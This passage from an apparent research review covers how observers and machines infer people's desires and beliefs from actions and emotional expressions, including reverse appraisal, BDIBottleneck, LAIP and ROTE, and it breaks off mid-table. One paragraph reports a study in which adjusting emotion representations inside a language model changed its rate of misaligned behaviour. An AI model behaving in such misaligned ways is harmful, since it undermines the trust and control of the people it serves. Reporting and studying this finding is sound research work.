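In a simplified form of his proposal, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus its expected effect on other outcomes:

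$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i\big[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid\neg o)\big]\big[V(x_i)-V(\neg x_i)\big].$$

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100, not having it at 0, and the injection itself at −1, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth $0.06\times100-1=5$ to her. If she believed it did nothing, it would be worth −1, and we would expect her to refuse it.

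De Font-Reaulx objects that an IRL system might conclude that a woman who gets a flu vaccine finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and so never learn that she wants to avoid flu. The criticism is fair if the system's states don't include having flu. If they do, IRL can assign the reward to staying healthy and treat the vaccine as a means to it. De Font-Reaulx accepts that model-based reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. He doesn't test his proposal experimentally, so we don't yet know how well a machine could fill in a person's values this way.

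Value-to-value inference also needs some values to start from. The formula still holds if we reverse the sign of every value in it. If Miriam wanted flu, she would value the vaccine at −6, not counting the injection itself, and she would still get vaccinated if she always chose the worst option for herself. An observer can use the formula to extend what they know about a person's desires, but not to rule out that the person is a reward minimiser.

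De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a mistake, for example whether it should help someone smoke who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health.

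## What emotions add to the inference of desires

An observer who knows only that Miriam got vaccinated cannot rule out that she wanted flu and made a bad choice. But if she looks relieved when a flu test comes back negative, she probably didn't want flu, and this inference doesn't depend on how well she plans.

This inference assumes that people tend to look pleased when they get what they want. Emotions do not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because someone could still save the odd explanation by adding that Miriam frowns when she is happy. But an assumption about faces may be safer than one about planning, because people plan badly in many different ways. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which ten-month-old infants looked longer when an agent reached its goal and then reacted unhappily.

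Emotions can also cause behaviour. A driver's anger at being cut off reveals what he wanted, but it may also make him do something he would never do when calm. There is good evidence that people use emotions to infer desires, but much less that machines predict people's actions better when they model emotions as causes.

### The intuitive theory of emotion

According to appraisal theories in psychology, an emotion arises from an appraisal, which is a person's evaluation of an event against their own desires and expectations. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, propose that ordinary observers apply a similar theory to other people, whether or not it is accurate. They draw this intuitive theory as a graph of causes:

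- The outcome of an event, together with the person's beliefs and desires, determines the appraisal and so the emotion.
- The emotion produces an expression, such as a smile, and influences the person's next action.
- The action leads to a new outcome, and the cycle starts again.

The observer can see outcomes, expressions and actions, and has to infer the rest. Appraisals simplify this inference by reducing each situation to a few features that matter to the person. In experiments with gambles, Ong and colleagues found that people's judgements of a player's feelings depended on the amount won and on the prediction error, which is the difference between that amount and the gamble's average payout. People expected a disappointing result to affect the player more than an equally large pleasant surprise. They also expected a player to feel worse after narrowly missing a bigger prize.

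The graph allows inferences in several directions.

| Inference | The observer knows | The observer works out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | She is smiling | She is happy |
| Third-person appraisal | She lost her wallet | She is sad |
| Finding the cause | She is sad | She may have lost her wallet |
| Combining cues | She lost her wallet but is smiling | How likely she is to be happy or sad |
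| Reverse appraisal | She got a gift and is surprised and happy | She wanted the gift and did not expect it |
| Counterfactual reasoning | She lost her wallet and is sad | She would not be sad if she still had it |

Reverse appraisal is the inference that recovers desires. If $x$ is the expression, $o$ the outcome, $e$ the emotion, and $b$ and $d$ the person's beliefs and desires, then

$$P(b,d\mid x,o)\propto P(b,d)\sum_e P(x\mid e)\,P(e\mid b,d,o).$$

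For each combination of belief and desire, the observer works out how likely each emotion is after the outcome, and how likely each emotion is to produce the observed expression. This is the same Bayesian inversion that IRL uses, with expressions instead of actions as the evidence.

### The same lunch with two different faces

Suppose either a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck visits an office each day, and a new colleague always buys his lunch from whichever one comes. Today the truck is Lebanese. His walk to it is no evidence that he prefers Lebanese food, since he would have walked to a Mexican truck too. An observer who thought the colleague equally likely to prefer either food will still think so when the colleague reaches the front of the queue.

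His facial expression can change this. The observer also doesn't know which truck he was expecting, so there are four combinations of desire and belief, each with a prior probability of 25%. The second column of the table gives invented probabilities that he will look disappointed when he sees the truck. If he doesn't look disappointed, he looks pleased.

| Desire and belief | Chance of a disappointed face | Posterior if disappointed | Posterior if pleased |
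|---|---|---|---|
| Wants Lebanese, expects Lebanese | 0.10 | 7% | 34% |
| Wants Lebanese, expects Mexican | 0.05 | 4% | 36% |
| Wants Mexican, expects Mexican | 0.80 | 59% | 8% |
| Wants Mexican, expects Lebanese | 0.40 | 30% | 23% |

If he looks disappointed, the probability that he wanted Mexican food rises from 50% to 89%. If he looks pleased, it falls to 30%. His face is weaker evidence about his belief, since the probability that he expected the Mexican truck rises to only 63% when he looks disappointed.

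Seeing his face earlier would help an observer infer what he expected to find. Suppose he looks pleased on the way to the truck 90% of the time when he expects the food he wants, and 10% of the time otherwise. If he looks pleased on the way and disappointed on arrival, the probability that he expected the Mexican truck rises to 85%, while the probability that he wanted Mexican food stays at 89%.

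People also hide their feelings. If he hides half of his disappointments behind a polite smile, a pleased face makes it only 58% likely that he likes Lebanese food, instead of 70%. A disappointed face is as informative as before, because nobody fakes disappointment in this example.

### Inferring beliefs and desires from faces

Wu and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one story, a woman hears that a plane has crashed on a route that her coworker John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. Participants learned what happened to John, saw a photograph of her reaction, and rated the plausibility of each of the four combinations of belief and desire. In a second story, she puts an unlabelled white powder in John's coffee and believes either that it is sugar or that it is poison.

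The model multiplies the probabilities of everything the participants saw:

$$P(B,D\mid A,O,R_0,R_1)\propto P(R_1\mid B,D,A,O)\,P(R_0\mid B,D,A)\,P(A\mid B,D)\,P(B,D).$$

Here $B$ and $D$ are her belief and desire, $A$ is her action, $O$ is the outcome, $R_0$ is her face when she anticipates the outcome and $R_1$ is her face when she learns it. The factor for the action is omitted in the plane story, where she does nothing. Separate groups of participants supplied the probabilities on the right by judging, for example, how likely she was to make a certain face given her belief and desire.

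When participants saw only her final reaction to the news about John, they worked out what she wanted but usually not what she believed. They identified the correct combination of belief and desire in two of eight versions of the story. When they also saw her face beforehand, they rated the correct combination highest in all eight. Children also seem to find beliefs harder to infer than desires. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017), when a character's expression stayed positive or stayed negative, five-year-olds recovered her desires but not consistently her beliefs.

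The coffee story shows how people combine faces with actions. It would make little sense for her to put the powder in John's coffee if she wanted him to live and believed it was poison. Participants who saw her happy surprise when he survived correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but they wrongly concluded that she had thought the powder was sugar. They gave more weight to the assumption that people act rationally than to her look of surprise. An IRL system that also assumes rationality could make the same mistake about people who act under coercion or from addiction.

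These are the correlations between each model's inferences and those of the participants.

| Experiment | Full model | Without emotions | Without actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, final face only | 0.954 | 0.147 | No action to leave out |
| Plane, both faces | 0.953 | 0.114 | No action to leave out |
| Plane, both faces, simpler expressions | 0.950 | 0.085 | No action to leave out |
| Coffee, final face only | 0.985 | 0.528 | 0.843 |
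| Coffee, both faces | 0.950 | 0.379 | 0.893 |

The model without emotions was bound to do badly because the character took the same action in every version of a story. Participants had little except her face from which to infer what she wanted. The experiments therefore show that people use emotional evidence when they have it, but not that faces are usually more informative than actions.

Wu and colleagues also trained a regression to predict participants' answers directly from features such as the outcome and how happy or surprised the face looked. On versions of the stories it had not trained on, its typical correlation with the participants was 0.583, compared with 0.957 for the full model. This is evidence against a simple direct mapping from features to answers, but the regression had only 33 training cases, so we can conclude little from it about large networks.

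Real faces are harder to read than these photographs. Ong and colleagues point out that intense joy and intense distress can look alike, and that people from different cultures read faces differently. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* criticises emotion inference research for focusing on isolated, stereotyped facial expressions. Strong results with such faces may overstate how much an observer could learn from a glance at someone in everyday life.

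### Computing emotions from inferred desires

An observer who can use someone's actions to infer what they want and expect should also be able to predict how they will feel. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that does this for a television game called "Split or Steal". Two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

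The model first infers a player's preferences from their choice, by inverse planning. It assumes that the player cares about money, about not ending up ahead of the other player and about not ending up behind. The expected utility of choice $a_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a_1)]=\sum_{a_2}\pi(a_2)\Big[\omega_M\,\nu(\text{money}-m)-\omega_A\,\nu(\text{ahead})-\omega_B\,\nu(\text{behind})\Big].$$

The player believes that the other player will choose $a_2$ with probability $\pi(a_2)$. Before learning the size of the pot, the player expected to win $m$. The function $\nu$ makes each extra dollar count for less, and the weights $\omega$ are the preferences to be inferred. Choices follow the Boltzmann formula. In the full version, the player also cares about reputation, that is, what the audience will infer about these weights from the choice.

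The model then computes 19 appraisals of the game's outcome. Most are of four types:

- Achieved utility is how much the player values what happened.
- Prediction error is the difference between that value and what the player expected.
- One counterfactual is how much better or worse things would have been if the other player had chosen differently.
- The other counterfactual is the same comparison for the player's own choice.

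Finally, the model converts the appraisals into 20 emotions, using weights learned from the predictions of 554 people. For instance, it predicts more envy when a player cares about not ending up behind and would have been less far behind if the opponent had chosen differently. A player whose opponent steals wins nothing, whether the player chose to split or steal. People still expect more envy from a player who split and more regret from one who stole, and the model reproduces this.

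Houlihan and colleagues tested the model on another 1,512 people's predictions for 20 individual players, each introduced by a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". The scores below measure agreement with those predictions, where 1 is perfect. The last column measures how well each model predicted the differences between people's expectations for an individual and for a generic player.

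| Model | Emotions overall | Differences between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice to their preferences | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only, no social preferences | 0.663 | 0.116 |

A model can thus predict the average player's emotions fairly well without inferring preferences from the choice, but it can barely predict how one player's emotions will differ from another's. The full model's score of 0.439 is modest, partly because people disagreed about the individual players. The model also relied on other participants' ratings of what each player valued, so it did not infer preferences from photographs on its own.

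The people in this study never learned how any player really felt, so the model captures shared expectations about emotions, which may be wrong. For evidence about actual feelings, Houlihan and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 real events. Given human ratings of 25 appraisals, a classifier picked the emotion the person had reported from 14 options in 51% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. Appraisals therefore carry a good deal of information about real emotions, at least when people supply the appraisals.

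### When an emotion changes the next action

Langley and colleagues note that emotional processes influence risky decisions, which could matter for autonomous cars and surgical robots. The existing formalism has room for such an influence. An observer could let both the actor's values and the quality of its choices depend on its emotion $e$:

$$\pi(a\mid s,e)\propto\exp\big(\beta_e\,Q_e(s,a)\big).$$

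Fear might lower $\beta_e$, so that a frightened person makes more mistakes and each step is weaker evidence of their goal. Anger might instead change $Q_e$ by making a confrontation temporarily attractive. An observer that ignored the anger might conclude that a driver who chases another car has a lasting desire to chase cars.

If an observer treats emotions as hidden causes of behaviour, it could attribute every odd action to a mood and learn nothing about desires from those actions. Adding emotions therefore makes desires harder to infer unless the observer has separate evidence of the emotion, such as a facial expression or tone of voice.

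Experiments on social games are often relevant to both roles of emotion, as evidence of desires and as a cause of behaviour. Ong and colleagues describe a study by de Melo and colleagues in which participants repeatedly chose between cooperating with a partner and acting selfishly. After both had cooperated, some participants saw their partner smile and others saw a frown. Participants took the expression as a sign of cooperative or competitive intentions and adjusted their own play. This study and the negotiation research reviewed in *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* show that people use emotions to predict behaviour. But the participants may have treated the smile as evidence of what their partner wanted, without thinking that happiness itself would cause the next move.

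Work on artificial agents has not gone much further. Houlihan and colleagues describe simulated agents that plan under uncertainty, compute appraisals from their own plans and changing beliefs, and infer other agents' appraisals. As of 2023, nobody had tested these simulations against human judgements. Computing an appraisal from a plan also leaves open how the resulting emotion should change the next plan.

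*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes when an agent in a conflict should reason about its opponent's mind. In the model, how accurately the agent understands its opponent is the sum of contributions from analysis, mental-state reasoning and intuition. Emotion enters only through intuition, which the model currently represents as a random term. Gurney recognises that emotion may lead people to escalate a conflict even when they know they shouldn't, but the model doesn't specify which emotions do this or how. It has not yet been simulated or fitted to data.

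The most direct evidence that an emotion-like state can change choices comes from a language model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the emotion representations, the model's preferences and its rate of misaligned behaviour changed. So a network can acquire emotion variables that affect its behaviour without a designer adding them. But these changes were in the model's own choices, so they do not show whether the model uses the representations to predict what an angry person will do.

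None of this work measures how much inferring a real person's emotion improves an observer's prediction of their next action. The critics' claim that emotions matter for action is plausible, but this work provides little support for it.

### How well language models judge emotions

Language models have read many descriptions of events and feelings, so they might have learned the intuitive theory of emotion without an appraisal module. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested this with 1,000 short scenes in which two people react in opposite ways to one event. In one scene, Maya collects a raffle prize while Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff about the result. The text never names an emotion, and the model has to choose one for each person from a list of ten.

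GPT-5.5 scored highest of the seven language models, averaging 67.3 out of 100 across the ten emotions. Its answers matched the final human labels for 59.7% of the positive emotions and 76.8% of the negative ones. Two human annotators, working independently, agreed with each other on 83.9% and 88.5%, respectively.

GPT-5.5 identified 96% of the cases of relief but only 20% of the cases of joy, and more than half of the cases it labelled as relief were something else. Unlike joy, relief requires that the person was worried beforehand. The model may therefore have correctly inferred that the outcome was welcome but wrongly inferred what the person had expected.

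Most such tests compare models' answers with the judgements of onlookers, who can be wrong. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real events from the people who experienced them. These people also explained why they felt as they did, rated 22 aspects of how they appraised the event, and reported their emotions. For half of the accounts, five other people gave their own interpretations. The stronger of the six language models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched or beat these observers on some tasks, but did less well at explaining the appraisals and recognising positive emotions.

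Sun and colleagues also replaced the narrator's explanation with an observer's conflicting one, to see whether the models' predictions would change accordingly. Models that predicted emotions well did not always respond correctly to this change. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models rely on associations between situations and emotions instead of reasoning through appraisals.

Telling a model to think about appraisals has helped only a little. In *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini's average score for classifying emotions in eleven languages was 38.0 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 39.0 with a prompt based on appraisal theory, and 41.3 with a prompt based on a rival theory that emphasises bodily arousal.

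Supplying the appraisals themselves seems to work better. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) tested models on video clips of people whose outward display differed from what they felt. GPT-5 identified the felt emotion 50% of the time from the video and subtitles, and 60% of the time when it also received appraisals from a separate analysis. Qwen3-VL improved from 40% to 51%. Asking GPT-5 to work out the appraisals itself made little difference.

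All these models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the scores may understate what language models can now do. The tests also mostly measure whether a model can predict the emotion a situation would cause, while inferring desires requires reasoning from the emotion back to what the person wanted.

### A new framework or more variables?

Models that infer desires from actions can also use emotions as evidence if they are given more variables. Wu and colleagues added facial reactions to a standard model of beliefs, desires and actions. Houlihan and colleagues computed appraisals from utilities, expectations and counterfactuals, which an inverse planner can already supply. Once the model included social preferences, the same calculations accounted for emotions such as envy and guilt. The critics are right that ordinary IRL ignores useful evidence in emotional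 reactions, but these results don't support their call for a different kind of model.

A model that treats emotions as causes of behavior may need to represent more than how angry someone is. Ong and colleagues compare John being angry, John being angry at a bad outcome, and John being angry at the unfair process that led to it. Anger at the outcome might only make him try again, while anger at the process might make him file a complaint. An observer has to represent what the anger is about to predict which he will do. Emotions can also change which of a person's goals comes first, and people sometimes act in order to change their emotions. Ong and colleagues say that current Bayesian graphs cannot represent the object of an emotion, but think that probabilistic programs, which describe uncertain processes in code, might do so. Such programs would give a richer model of the actor and still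 be Bayesian.

A more radical view is that a machine cannot understand people without sharing something of their emotional lives. In their editors' note in *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) ask whether Theory of Mind can be separated from the emotional and motivational conditions that produce it in humans, and leave the question open. The models of the plane crash and the television game had no emotions, yet they closely matched people's judgements. But each covered a situation in which the researchers had already listed everything the person might want.

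## Putting explicit beliefs and desires into learned systems

In the models of emotion, researchers specified how desires, expectations and events produce feelings. ToMnet needs no such theory, but its embeddings have no labels, so researchers can't read an actor's desires directly from them. One compromise is to train a network on examples but have it predict through variables with fixed meanings. Doering and colleagues built such a network for the pedestrians in their simulated town.

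The aim of making beliefs and desires explicit was to allow interventions, in which a researcher changes one inferred mental state, holds the rest fixed, and sees how the predicted behaviour changes. A network trained only to predict may learn that people with certain habits often visit a particular café, but it has no variable for their beliefs that a researcher can change to see where they would go if they thought the café was closed.

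### A goal predictor that sees only beliefs, desires and the current path

The town has four places for each of six purposes: attending class, getting food, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. A walker's preferences $\pi$ are 24 numbers that add up to one. Their beliefs $b$ are 24 ones and zeros, where a zero means the walker thinks the place is closed. Every place is actually open, so each zero is a false belief. Walkers choose only among places they believe are open, and take a route close to the shortest one.

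The network, BDIBottleneck, is named after beliefs, desires and intentions. It has three separate transformers, which summarise ten of the walker's past trips as $z_d$, five recent trips as $z_r$, and the current trip so far as $z_\tau$. From these it computes

$$\hat\pi=\mathrm{softmax}(W_d z_d+c_d),\qquad \hat b=\sigma\big(W_b[z_d,z_r]+c_b\big),\qquad \hat p_g=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\hat\pi,\hat b,z_\tau)\big).$$

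The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, $\sigma$ turns each score into a separate probability, and the MLP is a small neural network. The belief output compares past trips with recent ones because a change of habit is a clue to what someone believes. For example, someone who has stopped going to a café they often visited may think it is closed.

The last formula contains the bottleneck. The goal predictor does not take the summaries of earlier trips as input, so its only information about the walker's history is the 48 numbers in $\hat\pi$ and $\hat b$. A researcher can overwrite any of these numbers and run the goal predictor again.

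The training loss has a term for each output:

$$\mathcal L=-\log \hat p_g(g)+\sum_j \pi_j\log\frac{\pi_j}{\hat\pi_j}-\frac{5}{24}\sum_j w_j\big[b_j\log\hat b_j+(1-b_j)\log(1-\hat b_j)\big].$$

The first term penalises the network for giving the true destination $g$ a low probability. The second measures how far the inferred preferences are from the true ones, and the third does the same for beliefs. The weight $w_j$ is 5 for places the walker thinks are closed and 1 for the rest. Without this weighting, the network could do well on the third term by calling nearly everything open. Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 walkers. During testing it received only paths.

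### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

Doering and colleagues compared BDIBottleneck with three simpler networks. One received only the current path, another also received the earlier trips, and the third was trained on the same belief and desire labels as BDIBottleneck but had no bottleneck. They also tested two methods without neural networks. One counted past visits, and the other was a Bayesian inverse planner that combined this count with the assumption that walking is Boltzmann-rational. That assumption was close to the truth because the simulator generates nearly shortest routes.

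The table shows the percentage of destinations that each model ranked first for familiar walkers whose combinations of false beliefs were absent from training.

| Model | Quarter of path seen | Half | Three-quarters | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of past visits | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Current path only | 12.5 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| With earlier trips | 17.4 | 26.3 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
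| With earlier trips and labels | 16.3 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 43.6 |
| BDIBottleneck | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.9 | 51.9 |
| Bayesian inverse planner | 24.8 | 34.0 | 48.3 | 94.4 |

The inverse planner does so well on complete paths because they end at the destination. The networks average over all the points on a path, which gives less weight to the last one. Halfway along, BDIBottleneck does about as well as the inverse planner without a built-in model of how people choose their routes.

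The comparison with the labelled network is the fairest test of the bottleneck, because the two networks differ only in the goal predictor's input. The bottleneck added 8 percentage points on whole paths and 11 points for new walkers. In a second set of training runs, however, the labelled network did better when false beliefs were as rare as in the main experiment, averaging 25.3% against 19.6% for BDIBottleneck. When false beliefs were more common, the two were nearly equal, at 30.2% and 30.5%. Doering and colleagues therefore claim that the bottleneck makes the mental states editable with little loss of accuracy, not that it makes predictions more accurate.

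### Changing a desire, changing a belief

To change a desire, Doering and colleagues stopped the path halfway and replaced the inferred preferences with new ones. For example, for a walker on the way to class, they gave equal weight to the four places to eat and none to anywhere else. Such changes raised the predicted probability of the new category by an average of 34 percentage points. With more realistic preferences, averaged from walkers who had that purpose, the rise was about 15 points for familiar walkers and 13.5 for new ones.

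To change a belief, Doering and colleagues marked the walker's true destination as closed and the alternatives in its category as open. Simulated walkers never set out for places they think are closed, so the destination's probability should have dropped to zero. It fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. When the researchers counted each walker once instead of counting every trip, the effect was no longer statistically significant for familiar walkers ($p=0.052$) but remained clear for new ones.

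These tests show how much the goal predictor uses its inputs, but not whether its new predictions are right. Doering and colleagues therefore gave the simulated walker the same changed belief or desire and had the simulator choose a new destination. That destination was the network's first choice in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of change and the training data, and among its top five in 33% to 47%. Random guessing would give 4% for the first choice and 21% for the top five. The network did best on changes of desire. In this test, when false beliefs were rare, marking the destination as closed did not lower its predicted probability.

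### Why the belief part is weak

Part of the problem is that the network often fails to detect which places a walker thinks are closed. Its belief output is right about 76% of the time, but calling every place open would be right about 86% of the time. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of "closed" judgements that are correct with the share of closed places found. The network's F1 was 33% on the trips used to select the final version. A model that called everything open would score zero, as Doering and colleagues point out. But one that called everything closed would score 24%, because about 13.5% of the entries are closed:

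$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.135\times1}{0.135+1}\approx0.24.$$

Doering and colleagues mainly blame the rarity of false beliefs. When they added training patterns with up to 12 closed places, the F1 score on test trips rose from 39% to 52%. But labeling every place closed would also score higher in that setting, about 46%, so the rise is weak evidence that the network got better at detecting false beliefs.

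They also trained a version without the belief output or the recent trips. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full model's, whereas removing the desire output made predictions much worse. A false belief about a few of 24 places seldom changes where someone goes, so ignoring beliefs reduces accuracy only slightly. Doering and colleagues reply that the belief output is there for interventions, since the version without it has no beliefs to edit. That is a fair defence of the design, but this network's predictions barely change when beliefs are edited, so it doesn't yet predict the effects of these interventions well.

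### Where the labels could come from

The simulator provided true preferences and beliefs for training, but nobody can supply these for real pedestrians. Doering and colleagues suggest using frequently visited destinations as a substitute for desires, and events with a known date to infer beliefs. For example, if a traveller changes route only after a transport operator announces a disruption, the traveller probably didn't know about it before. The substitute for desires assumes that people mostly go where they want to go, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify this kind of assumption.

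Earlier networks faced the same shortage. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on actors' reports of their beliefs, and warned that no observer could predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world. They suggested learning a compact summary of an agent's beliefs that an observer could query when needed. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* describes a network that predicts each action from the current belief and intention, so people's observed actions can help train it. Doering and colleagues cite that work as evidence that training a network on beliefs and intentions can improve its accuracy and interpretability.

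*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* proposes that an observer use its own beliefs as labels to train a network that watches others. In the experiments, a planner searched mazes for a target that it could see only within a 5 by 5 window. It kept a probability for each square where the target might be, and these probabilities served as the labels. The observer learns from records of its own behaviour and applies what it has learned to others, so it does not have to imagine itself in the other agent's place each time, as it would under simulation theory.

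The study compared the network with and without an extra output for belief. This output did not feed into the prediction of the target, so the design resembles Doering and colleagues' labelled network without a bottleneck. These are the largest gains in accuracy at predicting which object the actor was after.

| Test trips | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Actor cannot yet see its target | 51.1% | 58.2% |
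| Target visible, with three other objects in line with it | 43.8% | 56.7% |

Each row reports the amount of training data that gave the largest gain; other amounts gave smaller gains. Still, it makes sense that learning about beliefs helped more when the actor was searching, because an actor that can see its target has no relevant uncertainty. The network also coped fairly well with actors that planned less thoroughly or moved at a different speed. But these actors still used the same planner as the observer, so the study doesn't show that a robot could learn about people's beliefs from its own.

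### Language models that propose the hypotheses

BDIBottleneck can represent only the 24 places and six purposes its designers gave it. Most inverse planners have the same limitation. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use a language model to write the list of possible desires and ordinary Bayesian inference to choose among them. Their method, LAIP, has four steps:

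1. The language model reads a description of the situation and proposes hypotheses about what the person wants, with a prior probability for each.
2. For each hypothesis, a separate request asks the model to consider what the person can see and estimate how likely they are to take each available action.
3. The person acts, and a program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. The result becomes the prior for the next action.

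The first test was a text version of the food-truck experiment. An actor passes an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see a Japanese one, then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the actor probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Out of 20 hypotheses, LAIP with the language model GPT-4o gave this one a probability of 48%. GPT-4o gave it only 1% when asked for the probabilities directly. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the actor still turned back, LAIP gave the same hypothesis a probability of 0.3%.

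In a second test with ten routes, LAIP's probabilities with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian model, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o alone. Smaller models did better when a program handled the arithmetic. LAIP with GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.62 when the program applied Bayes' rule, but about zero when GPT-3.5 applied it itself.

Gelpí and colleagues then used 300 scenarios from the MMToM-QA benchmark. In these scenarios, someone looks for objects in an apartment, and the observer has to infer which object they want. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column also includes a fourth type of question.

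| Observer | Person's belief is true | Belief is false | Belief has been updated | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| Earlier inverse planner with a language model | 77.3 | 68.0 | 30.7 | 61.7 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

LAIP scored highest overall among the machines, but it did little better than GPT-4 alone when the person had a false belief. Its lead over the earlier inverse planner came entirely from the questions about updated beliefs. Setting out the steps of inverse planning therefore did not guarantee good reasoning about false beliefs, because the language model still had to estimate what someone with such a belief would do.

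The method is most attractive when nobody can list the possibilities in advance. In one example, Carol watches her colleague Alice choose food on four occasions to work out where to hold her birthday party. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but only one of her four choices is something she likes. On the other occasions, the options are poor or she is ill and needs something plain. LAIP gave the two correct hypotheses a combined probability of 37%, while the language model alone gave them 5% and mostly favoured the explanation that Alice liked plain, cheap or comforting food. LAIP did better because it estimated how likely each choice would be in that situation. For example, someone in a small town with only fast food will eat fast food whatever they prefer.

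LAIP is expensive because it makes a separate request for every hypothesis at every step. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people.

Later systems use similar designs. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to predict a person's actions under each possible goal, then compares these predictions with what the person did. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes methods that automatically choose which mental states to consider. It also describes a method that trains a model without mental-state labels, using a planner's estimates of how likely each action was. The trained model infers mental states in a single pass.

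### Newer language models

The language models in these tests are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examined how models succeed at false-belief tasks, with most of the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared when the out-of-date representation was a photograph, as in Zaitchik's control for the Sally-Anne test.

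Doering and colleagues say that prompting a language model does not give researchers an internal belief they can edit. Sahin and colleagues' results qualify this point, suggesting that researchers may be able to find something similar inside the model, although it isn't specific to minds.

Newer models may infer beliefs correctly and still fail to use them. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), Claude identified every agent's beliefs in a set of scheduling problems, but only 67.9% of its plans were the best given those beliefs. In household tasks, supplying the correct beliefs raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 55% to 75%. The smaller Qwen-4B correctly answered every question about the beliefs it was given, but completed only 20% of the tasks. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gap between what 16 models that process both images and text say and what they do.

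BDIBottleneck has a milder version of this problem. Its goal predictor receives an explicit estimate of the walker's beliefs, but its predictions hardly change when that estimate does. A system needs to learn what follows from beliefs as well as represent them.

### Behaviour as code

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) question whether an observer usually needs to infer other people's beliefs and desires. When someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, a driver only needs to know how people normally cross roads, not where this person is going or what they think. They cite psychological research suggesting that people often see others as following scripts of this kind, and they propose representing the scripts as short computer programs.

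Their method is called ROTE, for "Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables". A language model reads what the actor has observed and done so far, and writes 30 Python programs that might explain it. Each program $\lambda$ gets a prior based on how probable the language model found its text. ROTE then compares the programs' predictions with the observed history $h$:

$$P(\lambda\mid h)\propto P(\lambda)\prod_i P(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda),\qquad P(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda)=\begin{cases}1-\epsilon & \text{if } \lambda \text{ predicts } a_i\\[2pt] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

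Here $o_i$ is what the actor observed before action $a_i$, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\epsilon$ allows for occasional actions that the program doesn't predict. With six possible actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the predicted action has probability 0.9 and each of the others has probability 0.02. If two programs have the same prior and one is right on all 20 steps while the other is wrong on two, the first is $(0.9/0.02)^2=45^2=2{,}025$ times as probable.

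ROTE replaces programs that make no correct predictions. To predict the next action, it runs the remaining programs on the current situation and weights each prediction by the program's probability. This is the same kind of Bayesian inference as in inverse planning, but it is over programs instead of goals and doesn't require running a planner for each goal.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, where actors followed ten scripts such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. They also used Partnr, a household simulator in which robots controlled by language models did chores. The table gives the percentage of actions that the best version of each method predicted correctly.

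| Test | ROTE | Language model asked directly | Inverse planning with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted actors, several steps ahead | 52 | 34 | 20 |
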